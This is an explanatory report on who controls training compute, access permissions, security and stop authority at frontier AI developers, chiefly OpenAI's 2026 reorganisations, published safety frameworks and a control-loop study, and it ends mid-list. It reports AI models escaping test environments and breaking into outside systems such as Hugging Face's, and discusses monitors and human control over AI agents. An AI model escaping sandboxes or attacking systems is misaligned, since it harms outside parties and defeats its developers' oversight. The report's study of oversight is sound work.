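# Who controls training compute, access permissions and security inside frontier AI developers

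## What there is to control, and what it means to control it

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Training such a model takes a lot of compute, meaning processors and time on them, and the people training it need access to code, data and the unfinished model. Someone at the company must decide which team gets the processors, who may access the model, how strictly to isolate the machines it trains on, and when to halt the work. Executives, research leads, infrastructure engineers, security staff and directors each hold some of these powers, and outsiders can seldom see how they are divided.

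The question became practical in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a company post of 18 August, describes what followed: a two-week pause in one kind of training, a larger run still on hold, and stricter rules for the machines its researchers use. Posts like this make OpenAI the best documented case, but they are the company's own account, and other developers may arrange things differently.

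### The cluster, the run, the weights and what surrounds them

The cluster is the set of connected processors on which a developer trains and runs its models. Its capacity is finite, so every job, including safety work, takes time from some other job. OpenAI estimates that monitoring inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) adds roughly 20% to the compute that the monitored inference uses.

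A training run is one long job on the cluster, a program that adjusts a model over days or weeks and saves copies along the way. A team can usually pause a run and resume it from a saved copy, so stopping one delays the work and adds expense but seldom destroys the model.

The weights are the numbers that determine how a trained model behaves, and anyone who copies them has the model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company protects unreleased weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logging and a requirement that more than one person approve access. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve published company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found that eleven include commitments to secure weights.

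Code is easier to overlook. It includes the programs that run the training, score the model's work and manage the cluster. Anyone who can change these programs can change what a training run does without touching the weights. AI systems increasingly write such code through internal deployment, which is the use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before release. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) count the loss of human control over a developer's codebase and infrastructure among the outcomes the developer must prevent, and note that this can happen gradually, with no single dramatic failure.

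Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove they are allowed to access a system. Permitted users need them to get in, and anyone who steals a credential gets the same access as the user it was issued to.

The network boundary determines which machines can reach one another and which can reach the internet. OpenAI reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it now cuts the entire training cluster off from the internet. Under its August rules, it was already aiming for a boundary that would hold even if an attacker or a model had taken over one program inside it.

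The research environment consists of the clusters, code, tools and networks used to train and test models before release. Controlling one of these does not give someone control over the others. A researcher with a large share of processors can do little with them if the security team has closed the only system her job can run on.

### The right to decide and the means to do it

Formal authority is the recognised right to make a decision, and it comes from a policy, a post or a board resolution. Operational control is the ability to put a decision into effect, for example by granting access or stopping a computing job. Different people often hold the two.

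Suppose an engineer on night duty holds administrator credentials for the cluster. She can end any job on it with one command, but company policy gives her no right to end another team's run, and if she does so on her own judgement she may have to explain a lost week of work. The chief executive has that right but no account on the cluster, so he must find someone with access who is awake, willing, and sure that the order comes from him.

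Economists have a close relative of this distinction. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, separate the right to decide from "real authority", the effective control over decisions, and they explain the gap by who knows what. In their model a superior and a subordinate must choose a project, and neither knows at first what each project is worth. The superior finds out with probability E, the subordinate with probability e, and both pay for trying. A superior who knows the facts picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate knows them, he proposes his own favourite, and she approves it because choosing blind would be worse. Her expected payoff is

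E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

where B is the profit from her favourite project, α is a number between 0 and 1 for how well his favourite serves her too, and g(E) is the cost of her effort to learn. The middle term covers the cases in which he really decides. Suppose, purely for illustration, that E is 0.2 and e is 0.9. The superior then decides in 20% of cases and the subordinate in 72%; in the remaining 8% neither knows enough and nothing goes ahead. She holds formal authority in every one of them.

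A head of research is in a similar position when they have one morning to read a safety argument that a team spent a month writing. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority downwards, and both are common at frontier developers.

Their model, which assumes that a superior who knows better can always overrule, leaves out an important difficulty on a computer cluster. Overruling there takes time and requires a credential or a person who has one. Carlucci and colleagues describe a failure they call procedural delay, in which the responsible person correctly sees that a system must stop, but the company's decision process takes so long that the order comes too late. An executive may therefore lack the knowledge to decide well or the means to carry out the decision, and better briefings fix only the lack of knowledge.

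People also confuse control with three other things. The first is accountability, the duty to answer for the result afterwards. It can fall on someone who had neither the right nor the means to prevent the result, such as a security chief who asked for a risky service to be shut down but was overruled.

The right to advise is weaker than it can look on an organisation chart. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on severe risks, a group of internal leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees those decisions. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also states that leadership makes the final decision. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, cites the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers could advise on the launch but not veto it, and the people who decided were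 under political pressure. Advice can still carry great weight if leaders customarily follow it, but that custom may change when the people do.

Owning the company gives even less direct control over the cluster. Shareholders normally decide only a few matters, such as mergers, changes to the charter and the election of directors. Aghion and Tirole note that shareholders have limited control over the board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. An owner who wanted to stop a training run would have to act through the board, then the executives, then the division running it.

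### Rules for handing out access

Least privilege is the rule that each person or program gets only the access required for the task. In its *Issue Brief* on foundational security practices, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, recommends applying this rule to both people and software to protect against break-ins and insiders.

Standing privilege is access that lasts until someone removes it, rather than access granted for one task. It is convenient, but it accumulates because people keep their old permissions when they change projects. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* reported earlier that OpenAI had built a tool, AccessManager, to give researchers only temporary access. But in August 2026 OpenAI listed a reduction in standing privileges among its new measures, so a fair amount of standing privilege must have remained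 after the tool was built.

Multi-party approval requires two or more authorised people to agree before a sensitive action goes ahead. The Frontier Model Forum calls it quorum-based access and recommends it to guard against malice and error.

These rules help explain why the right to control a system and the means to control it often belong to different people. A chief executive has no daily task that requires administrator access to a cluster, so a company that follows least privilege will correctly withhold it from him. The company then needs a reliable way to ensure that someone else carries out his decisions.

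Multi-party approval also suits some actions much better than others. Requiring two signatures to copy the weights out of the cluster makes theft harder, but requiring them to stop a run delays the stop. Aghion and Tirole point out more generally that intervening is harder when several superiors must all agree to it. This is the argument for stop authority, which is the right and the means to halt a training run, an evaluation or a running model without asking anyone else.

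### The usual posts

Titles and reporting lines vary from company to company, but most of the powers fall to a handful of posts:

- **Chief executive:** settles what the other executives cannot agree on, and answers to the board.
- **Head of research:** decides which models and experiments the company pursues, and so which runs come first.
- **Head of infrastructure:** operates the clusters and the software that assigns jobs to them.
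- **Chief information security officer (CISO):** runs the company's security programme, including the standard for research environments.
- **Safety advisory group:** internal safety leaders who review risks and safeguards and recommend what to do.
- **Board committee:** directors who oversee management's decisions on safety and security.

### A constructed example: starting a large reinforcement learning run

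In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, and a program or another model grades the attempt. Training then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the tasks involve software, the model writes and runs code many thousands of times. Because the model acts during training, its computing environment matters more than it would for a model that only reads text.

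The following case is a constructed example; the company and the numbers are invented. A research team wants to train a new model on long programming tasks, using 20,000 processors for six weeks. The decisions come in this order:

1. **Who grants the processors?** The head of research ranks the run above two others. The head of infrastructure finds the capacity, but three weeks later than the team wants, and the chief executive settles the date.
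2. **Who grants access?** Infrastructure staff give eleven researchers permission to start and inspect the run, expiring after six weeks. Copying the weights elsewhere takes two approvers.
3. **Who sets the isolation required?** The CISO requires all code the model writes to run in a sandbox, a sealed compartment with no route to the internet. The team asks to keep one connection to a public software library. That would need a security exception, a recorded permission to work below the standard for a stated reason and time. The CISO refuses it.
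4. **Who accepts the safety argument?** The team writes up why the run is safe enough. The safety advisory group recommends a smaller trial run beforehand, and the head of research accepts both the argument and the condition.
5. **Who watches?** Automated monitors follow what the model does, and they page a security engineer and a safety researcher when something looks wrong.
6. **Who can stop it?** On the ninth night an alert comes in. Company policy allows the engineer on duty to pause any run, and she has the credentials, so she pauses this one. Restarting it takes the head of research and the CISO together.

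Someone is responsible for every decision here, and the engineer on duty has both the authority and the ability to act. Real arrangements are less clear-cut, as OpenAI's own account of 2026 shows.

After the Hugging Face break-in, the people who certified OpenAI's computing environments as secure temporarily had more say over the use of its processors than the people who allocated them. OpenAI paused frontier models in its research clusters wherever a job could execute code or use tools that reached the internet, then reviewed the jobs one by one to decide which could resume. In mid-August, a significant number of training and testing jobs for Astra, a model it had not yet released, were still waiting for environments that met the new isolation standard.

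The safety argument in the fourth step is called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured and defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a given setting, a practice with a history in safety-critical industries. OpenAI's post *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) applies the idea before deployment and argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI admits that its own documents are not yet as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

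The constructed company is weak at this step because its head of research accepts the argument for a run that he himself ranked first. OpenAI's guidelines address this problem by requiring someone else to write a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, according to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn. The training team must reply to that report. Senior reviewers, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then each have a veto. The senior leader in charge of the run is responsible for the safety case and for the response to any incident. OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into effect when it published them, so they are evidence of what it intends, but not yet of how its reviewers behave when a veto would be expensive.

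OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams when monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Its public description does not identify who on those teams can carry out the pause. Eight of the twelve developer policies that METR compared set conditions for halting development. But when Carlucci and colleagues used public frameworks, reports and laws to reconstruct a generic developer's chain of control, they found no one named as having the authority to pause or restrict a model in internal use. They note that a developer may have given someone this authority without disclosing it.

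## Which executives security, safety and infrastructure report to

A reporting line runs from an employee up through their managers to the chief executive and the board. The manager above a security or safety team normally sets its budget, including how many people it may hire. That manager also chooses the team's leader and appraises the leader's work, which affects the leader's pay and next post. The manager can also remove the leader, sometimes quickly. In August 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called the chief revenue officer, eight months into her job, to tell her that her time at the company was coming to an end, according to The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*.

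Reporting lines also determine who settles disputes, because a disagreement between two teams goes up to the first person who manages both. Suppose a CISO wants to close a research cluster for two weeks to repair its isolation, and the head of research objects. If the CISO reports to the head of research, the head of research decides, and nobody more senior has to hear about it. If both report to the chief executive, the CISO can take her case there instead.

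A hypothetical example shows why it matters which executive decides. Suppose the two-week closure costs the company $2 million, and that without the repair there is a 5% chance of a break-in costing $100 million. The expected loss from a break-in is $5 million, so the company should close the cluster. But if the chief executive appraises the head of research mostly on release dates, the head of research might feel the whole cost of the delay and only a fifth of the cost of a break-in. He would then weigh $2 million against $1 million and keep the cluster open, even if he were careful and honest. An executive who felt the same share of both costs would choose the repair.

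Written rules can soften this by giving the security chief a veto or a direct route to the board. An overloaded manager may also leave decisions to whoever knows the facts, as Aghion and Tirole's model predicts. The reporting line then matters less than who has time to read the relevant documents.

### OpenAI's changes of March, July and August 2026

At the start of 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, directly oversaw the safety and security teams. In March he told staff he was giving this up to concentrate on supply chains, raising capital and building data centres, The Information reported.

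The evidence for where the two teams went is weaker. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a web post that credits The Information, reports that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Brockman. Later reporting is consistent with this. Chen wrote the memo that reorganised the safety teams in July, which he is unlikely to have done without authority over them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026), a New York Times article, cites employees who said that Brockman and the CISO, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions and that Altman was not closely involved.

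In July OpenAI merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. Her new title was vice-president of research and safety. Wired first reported the change, based on a memo from Chen. According to PYMNTS's summary of that story, *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure*, Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems, reporting to Glaese, because Johannes Heidecke was leaving the post. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, from the critical newsletter aidatumpoint, says Glaese reports to Chen. If that is right, and Chen reports to Altman, there are now two managers between the head of safety systems and the chief executive, compared with apparently none in February.

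In July, Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* noted that OpenAI still had a head of preparedness, the executive responsible for assessing severe risks from its models. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. Neither side disputes that a senior person inside an existing team handles each subject, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team. The spokesperson also called Jain "our head of safety", though the July memo had made her only the interim head.

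The Safety Advisory Group is a separate body that recommends safeguards to OpenAI's leadership. An OpenAI spokesperson said in 2025 that the company had consolidated "all governance" of safety under the group, with Sandhini Agarwal as chair, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. Agarwal left OpenAI in July 2026.

Security also gained a second executive. According to a November 2026 Reuters investigation carried by NDTV, Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, took charge of an internal initiative to secure OpenAI's own systems. In August he reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to improve its security infrastructure. Two people familiar with the matter described his role to Reuters, and one of them gave the figure of a quarter. Stuckey, who joined in October 2024, remains CISO. Reuters does not explain how the two men divide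 the work. If Stuckey sets the security standards but Sottiaux directs the engineers, Stuckey has to persuade Sottiaux to get those engineers to fix problems.

Sottiaux probably reports to Brockman, though this is an inference. Brockman took over the product business from Fidji Simo when she went on medical leave in April 2026, and he kept it when she resigned in July. CNBC called him the company's new second-in-command, according to PYMNTS.

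The reporting on infrastructure is less complete. Altman took charge of building data centres himself. Brockman told reporters in July that he had been "very focused" on compute and "model execution" the year before and had since turned to what he calls the compute-powered economy, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). None of these accounts identifies who runs the research clusters day to day or who manages that person.

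| Function at OpenAI | Start of 2026 | By November 2026 | Evidence for the later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety systems | Heidecke, with Altman overseeing directly | Jain, under Glaese, under Chen | Chen's memo, through PYMNTS; aidatumpoint for the last step |
| Assessment of catastrophic risks | Preparedness team | Research leaders under Jain | OpenAI's spokesperson, to The Next Web |
| Company security | Stuckey, with Altman overseeing directly | Stuckey, probably under Brockman | Intelligibberish, second-hand; Frenkel and colleagues on daily decisions |
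| Initiative to secure internal systems | No separate initiative reported | Sottiaux, probably under Brockman | Anonymous sources in NDTV; the line to Brockman is inferred |
| Product business | Simo | Brockman | CNBC, through PYMNTS |
| Building data centres | Brockman had worked on compute in 2025 | Altman | The Information; Axios for 2025 |

These reporting lines are OpenAI's alone and are a poor guide to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Differences in ownership alone can allow different reporting lines. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams belong to large companies with other businesses, so a security chief for the whole group could report to someone with little stake in any one model. Elon Musk merged xAI with his rocket company SpaceX. OpenAI has hired people from xAI's compute team, including Uday Ruddarraju and Brent Mayo, according to Arroyo (2026) in *OpenAI poaches another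 SpaceX sales lead for cybersecurity business*.

Frenkel and colleagues report that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked outside systems, although OpenAI has the largest known number of such incidents. Unless all four companies have the same reporting lines for security, OpenAI's reporting lines can explain only part of the failure.

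### Where a dispute at OpenAI ends

Suppose Jain's staff want more tests before a model trains any further, and a research team does not. Glaese is responsible for both safety and research, so she can decide. An appeal goes to Chen, whose job is research. The disagreement leaves the research organisation only if one of them chooses to take it to Altman.

OpenAI's security staff report up to Brockman, who also runs the product business, including what CNBC described as the company's most important and profitable projects. When security staff want to delay a product, he has to weigh one of his duties against the other.

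A dispute between security and research would go to Altman, because Brockman and Chen head separate lines and only Altman manages both. Brockman might settle it sooner as second-in-command. This structure formally gives security more independence from research than safety has, but Altman would be ruling on a subject that, by his employees' account, he does not follow closely, and he would depend on what the two executives told him.

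### The case for placing safety and security with the builders

Chen mainly argues that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". A reviewer who first sees a finished model can only approve or refuse it, and by then refusing is most disruptive. If a safety researcher is present when the team chooses its training tasks, the researcher can get a risky one dropped with almost no disruption.

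Chen's argument for earlier involvement seems right as a claim about how research works, but OpenAI's record offers little support for it so far. The merger came in the same month as the Hugging Face break-in, too late to have prevented or caused the testing practices behind it. The older evidence fits Chen's argument poorly. Months before the break-in, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Frenkel and colleagues viewed the messages. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. Earlier involvement would not have helped these two employees, because the executives had heard their warning and put the schedule first.

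One argument for spreading OpenAI's risk specialists among existing teams is that a central risk team can collect warnings that nobody acts on, and its members may understand the models less well than the engineers who build them. The Next Web makes this argument but also objects that no single team then has the whole picture. The objection has some force in the Hugging Face case, which required a model that was both able to hack and inclined to do so without instructions. Specialists in cybersecurity would have seen only the ability, and those in alignment only the inclination. Under the August arrangement, Jain is the person placed to combine what they find, so the arrangement depends a lot on how much time she spends doing this.

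The argument from shared resources has better evidence. Safety and security work needs engineers and processors, and the people who build models and products control most of both. Sottiaux could move a quarter of the production engineers to security because he already had authority over them, while a CISO without that authority would have had to ask. OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing* describes how the company also called an internal "code red" and brought together more than 250 people from its security, applied and research groups to examine hundreds of systems. This group may or may not include the engineers Sottiaux moved. Either way, builders supplied labour that a security department could not have hired in weeks.

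The history of OpenAI's superalignment team also suggests that a separate safety team achieves little unless someone enforces its compute budget. OpenAI set up the team in 2023 to keep future AI systems from escaping human control, and promised it a fifth of the company's compute. According to Tech Brew, the New Yorker reported that the team received about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. The team had its own leaders and a public pledge, but it still depended on others for processors.

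But the lent resources can be taken back, and if Sottiaux remains responsible for product development, he will face pressure to return those engineers when a launch slips. The decision may well be his. A code red is also an emergency measure, and OpenAI's need for one suggests that its ordinary budgets had left security short, whichever executive was in charge.

Chen's memo also says that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and so had "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever. One executive in charge of both sides can quickly settle disagreements that two departments might prolong. aidatumpoint objects that Chen blames speed for the problem but does nothing to reduce it. That was fair in July, but OpenAI did slow down in August, with the two-week pause in RL training, so the newsletter was wrong to assume that the new structure ruled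 out a slower pace. The reorganisation also caused disruption. Axios cites Wired's report that the teams overseeing alignment for the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as OpenAI was discovering the break-ins.

### The case against it

The worry about conflict of interest assumes that executives who build models are accountable mainly for progress and revenue, and that this affects how they judge risk. The first claim is easy to support at OpenAI, where Brockman is responsible for products as well as security and the company is preparing to sell shares to the public.

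The second is harder to show. The best evidence is the reply to the two employees, in which executives gave the release schedule as their reason for going ahead. But the published account does not name those executives, and the emails may date from before Altman handed security over. Brockman has also said that OpenAI underestimated its models' cyber capabilities, as reported in The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. An executive with products to release might be expected to make that error, but so might an independent reviewer using the same tests.

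Some of Brockman's commercial interests favour security. OpenAI is building a cybersecurity business and has hired a head of sales for it, and many more break-ins that OpenAI itself caused would hurt that business. Sottiaux's reassignment of engineers also went against the short-term interest of his own products. Both facts weaken the claim that a product executive will always neglect security. They are weaker evidence about how such an executive would treat risks that customers never see, such as a model that behaves badly only inside the training cluster. Sottiaux also acted after a public scandal had drawn in federal officials, so outside pressure, rather than the reporting line, may have prompted the reassignment.

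Moving safety and security back under Altman would not remove the conflict either, because he is raising the capital. When the superalignment team's leaders quit in May 2024, OpenAI moved their researchers into its wider research arm, the same kind of merger it carried out in 2026. Holmes, writing in The Information, agreed with critics who doubted the 2024 move, partly because the new structure appeared to put more power directly under Altman. Critics have therefore faulted OpenAI for bringing safety closer to the chief executive and, two years later, for moving it away from him. Both times, they wanted someone whose success did not depend on releasing products. OpenAI may have no such executive, and the board's safety committee comes closest. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group campaigning over OpenAI's corporate structure, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that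 it had twice formally requested delays to models.

The other main objection is that a safety team inside research has less leverage to block a product than one that reports separately, a view that The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* attributes to critics. The reasoning is that an employee cannot hold up her manager's project for long unless the manager agrees.

The August pause is some evidence that safety staff kept influence under the merged structure, since OpenAI would presumably have continued the training if they had lost all of it. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and the pause came after the break-in was widely known. Chen, Brockman or Altman could have ordered it without any safety employee having the power to insist on it. A delay that safety staff won against the wishes of research leaders, when nobody outside was watching, would be better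 evidence. No such case has become public since the merger, though one that went smoothly might never do so.

OpenAI's September guidelines on training runs would give the head of safety a formal veto, an improvement on the right to advise. The veto would also make the reporting line more important. A research head or vice-president would hold a veto too, and Jain, the head of safety, reports to Glaese, a vice-president of research. If Glaese approves a run and Jain refuses it, Jain has blocked someone who appraises her work and can recommend her replacement. She may still refuse, but she is less likely to when the case is doubtful, as most cases that reach a veto are.

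The power to dismiss staff has already led to a dispute at OpenAI. In September 2026 its security team asked three outspoken safety researchers to unlock their personal phones, and the company fired them a week later, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. The researchers contest this. They had warned internally that some new model designs could be harder to understand or control, and had pressed for more cooperation across the industry.

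The public evidence does not settle which account is correct, but it does show a conflict between security and safety. The security team was protecting secret model designs, while the researchers wanted more outside scrutiny of how companies keep such models under control. A single strong executive in charge of both would have faced the same conflict. This arrangement is commonly proposed on the view that "safety and security" are one interest that research might override. Separate reporting lines at least give each side someone to argue for it, provided the person above them both will listen.

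The arguments for integration are mostly about where people work and whose engineers they can use, while the arguments against it are mostly about who appraises them and who hears their appeals. A developer can decide these matters separately. It could seat safety researchers beside the people training the model, lend them engineers from the product side, and still have the board's committee approve the appointment, pay and removal of the head of safety. The same would work for a CISO. The drawback is that a research chief may confide less in a colleague he does not manage, and some of the early influence that Chen wants depends on being trusted with half-formed plans. According to what has been reported so far, OpenAI has not separated these matters for either post, with Jain's appeals going to research executives and Stuckey's probably going to the executive who runs the products.

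## What published frameworks assign, and what they leave blank

Most of what outsiders know about OpenAI's reporting lines comes from leaked memos and unnamed employees. Developers publish their own accounts of who decides what mostly in frontier safety frameworks. These policies cover how a company tests its models for severe risks, which safeguards it applies and who oversees the work.

METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first that September. Sixteen companies promised to write one at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and by December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research institute GovAI, credits the frameworks as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. California's law, SB 53, requires a large developer to publish its framework and comply with it. This makes a framework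 firmer evidence than an ordinary company post, though it is still the company's own account of how it intends to work.

METR found that all twelve policies contain something on accountability, but a company can promise oversight without naming who will provide it. Meta's policy is that "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical risk threshold and Meta cannot reduce the risk. That "we" could mean the chief executive, a committee or the team training the model. Amazon's policy is more specific, making the development team responsible for applying safeguards.

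### Recommending, approving and being informed

The verbs in a framework matter as much as the job titles. Someone who must approve a decision can block it, while someone who recommends one can only advise. Someone who is only informed of a decision needs some other power to change it, such as a board's power over executives.

OpenAI has two frameworks. The current version of the *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025. In May 2026 the company added the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the new laws, and said in the announcement that the older document remained the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

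Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, gives most decisions to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. It also gives a role to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect some of Anthropic's directors and have no financial stake in the company.

| Post or body | Recommends or proposes | Decides or approves | Is informed |
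|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Safety Advisory Group | Safeguards, deployment, changes to either framework | Whether an unclear case falls under the *Preparedness Framework*; whether a model has crossed a capability threshold | Test results and safeguard reports |
| **OpenAI:** chief executive or designee | | Deployment; acceptance of the remaining risk | The group's advice |
| **OpenAI:** board and its safety committee | | The board may reverse a decision | The committee may review decisions and demand reports |
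| **OpenAI:** CISO, head of safety systems, head of preparedness, chief compliance officer, general counsel | Changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework* | | |
| **Anthropic:** chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Changes to the policy | Risk Reports, and the development and deployment plans that follow from them | Feedback from staff |
| **Anthropic:** board | | Changes to the policy; some Risk Reports | Other Risk Reports |
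| **Anthropic:** Long-Term Benefit Trust | | Choice of outside reviewers; some Risk Reports | Other Risk Reports; regular briefings |

### OpenAI's roles

The *Frontier Governance Framework* assigns responsibility for managing risk to legal entities rather than to people. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Irish company's directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. For more detail, OpenAI refers the reader to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework*.

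In that appendix, OpenAI gives every final decision to the chief executive or "a person designated by them". The Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster", meaning that leadership may decide without waiting for its advice. Leadership also appoints the group's chair and members to one-year terms, so it could soon replace members who kept giving unwelcome advice. Because the chief executive can designate anyone, outsiders cannot tell from the framework whether Altman, Chen or somebody else accepted the risk of a particular model.

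The group has more power at the start of the process. When it is unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* covers a model, the group makes the final decision, and a model it leaves out does not go through the rest of the review. After OpenAI's leaders make a decision, the board can reverse it or order a different course. But the leaders do not need the board's agreement beforehand, so the directors must learn of a decision and object to it in order to change it.

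Published frameworks give security executives surprisingly few duties. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists the company's security measures but no post that sets or approves them. It mentions the CISO only in the section titled "Update and approval process", as one of the people who may propose a change to the framework. The legal department decides which updates are required. The board's safety committee and the Irish directors see material changes "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days. The section does not identify who approves changes.

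Some of these roles may already be out of date. It is unclear what a head of preparedness would now lead, because the fate of the Preparedness team is in dispute. OpenAI also expected, in its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, to revise the document before any of its models reached "Critical" capability, the level that requires safeguards even during development. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was still rewriting it in August 2026, although it had determined that Astra might already have reached that level in cybersecurity.

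### Anthropic's roles

Anthropic builds its process around Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Internal experts draft a report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and how it affects plans to develop or deploy models. Afterwards, the board and the trust receive the decision, the report and the colleagues' criticism.

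The order changes if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little danger because rivals' models exist anyway. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This is a real check, but it depends on whether the argument plays "a major role", and Anthropic leaves questions of interpretation to the responsible scaling officer. The officer can therefore influence whether one of their own decisions goes to the board.

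Requiring two people to approve a report looks stronger than letting one person decide, as OpenAI does. How much stronger depends on details Anthropic's policy omits, such as what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer and who can remove them. An officer whom the chief executive can replace at will is closer to an adviser than to a second approver. Anthropic does provide for complaints about the officer, and at least one recipient must be a board member.

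In April, Anthropic (2026) strengthened the trust by letting the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. At OpenAI, the advisory group recommends changes to the *Preparedness Framework*, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The executives whom that framework is supposed to restrain can therefore rewrite it unless the board intervenes.

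A report every few months cannot cover each training run. Between reports, the responsible scaling officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, and Anthropic explains in its next report decisions to use a significantly riskier model inside the company. The policy gives a CISO no role. In non-binding plans from 2024, Anthropic described an Executive Risk Council that would oversee its security programmes, so someone may be responsible for that oversight even though the current policy does not mention them.

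Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic lists a role that divides processors among teams. The closest is the duty to provide enough resources for the safety policy itself. At OpenAI that duty belongs to the chief executive or a designee, and at Anthropic the responsible scaling officer oversees it. Both companies assign decisions about releasing models more clearly than decisions about training and testing them. OpenAI applies the *Frontier Governance Framework* to models it has released, and only "in some cases" to models it uses internally. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, before any release decision.

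### Google DeepMind's framework

Outside accounts of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* focus on its thresholds rather than on oversight roles. DeepMind defines "critical capability levels", the abilities at which a model could cause severe harm without precautions. METR lists the framework among those that set conditions for halting both development and deployment. Carlucci and colleagues gave examples of oversight roles in company frameworks, naming officers and committees at Anthropic and OpenAI but citing DeepMind's framework without one. Because their list was not meant to be complete, the omission is weak evidence about DeepMind.

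### How Carlucci and colleagues searched for missing controllers

Carlucci and colleagues wanted to know whether the published rules would together form a working system of control over AI agents that write code inside a developer. They used Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a method for finding safety problems in a planned system before it is built. STECA normally begins with a concept of operations, a document in which engineers describe who controls what. No AI developer publishes one, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their generic developer from the public sources.

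They then divided the document into control loops. Each loop has a controller, an action, the thing acted on and feedback that shows the controller the current state. In one loop, a human reviewer approves or rejects a change to shared code. The reviewer receives feedback from the change itself, an AI reviewer's comments and the results of automated tests. That loop has all four parts, but where the published sources lacked a part, Carlucci and colleagues marked it "absent" instead of guessing.

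The study made one exception, for practices so common in the industry that their omission from a framework would not suggest the developer lacked them. It counted these practices as present and examined who governs them. Without this exception, the study would have reported many trivial gaps.

The finished model has 21 rows, one for each control relationship, and 15 controllers. Only six of the controllers are human roles. Five are AI systems, such as monitors that read an agent's reasoning, and four are pieces of infrastructure. Checking the rows for completeness and consistency produced about 50 items. A second pass was designed to compare the resulting requirements with research, whistleblower accounts and press investigations, and to mark each requirement as evidenced, violated or unknown. A developer would have to disclose information about each unknown before an outsider could check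 it.

Only some of the 50 items are about missing people. The missing people are mostly higher up, among those who write policy and coordinate the others. For monitoring and enforcement, where companies publish a lot, most of the questions are about whether a control is fast or large enough. For instance, a human may review an alert about 30 minutes after an agent finishes its work, and an agent can do a lot in that time.

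Four rows have no controller at all:

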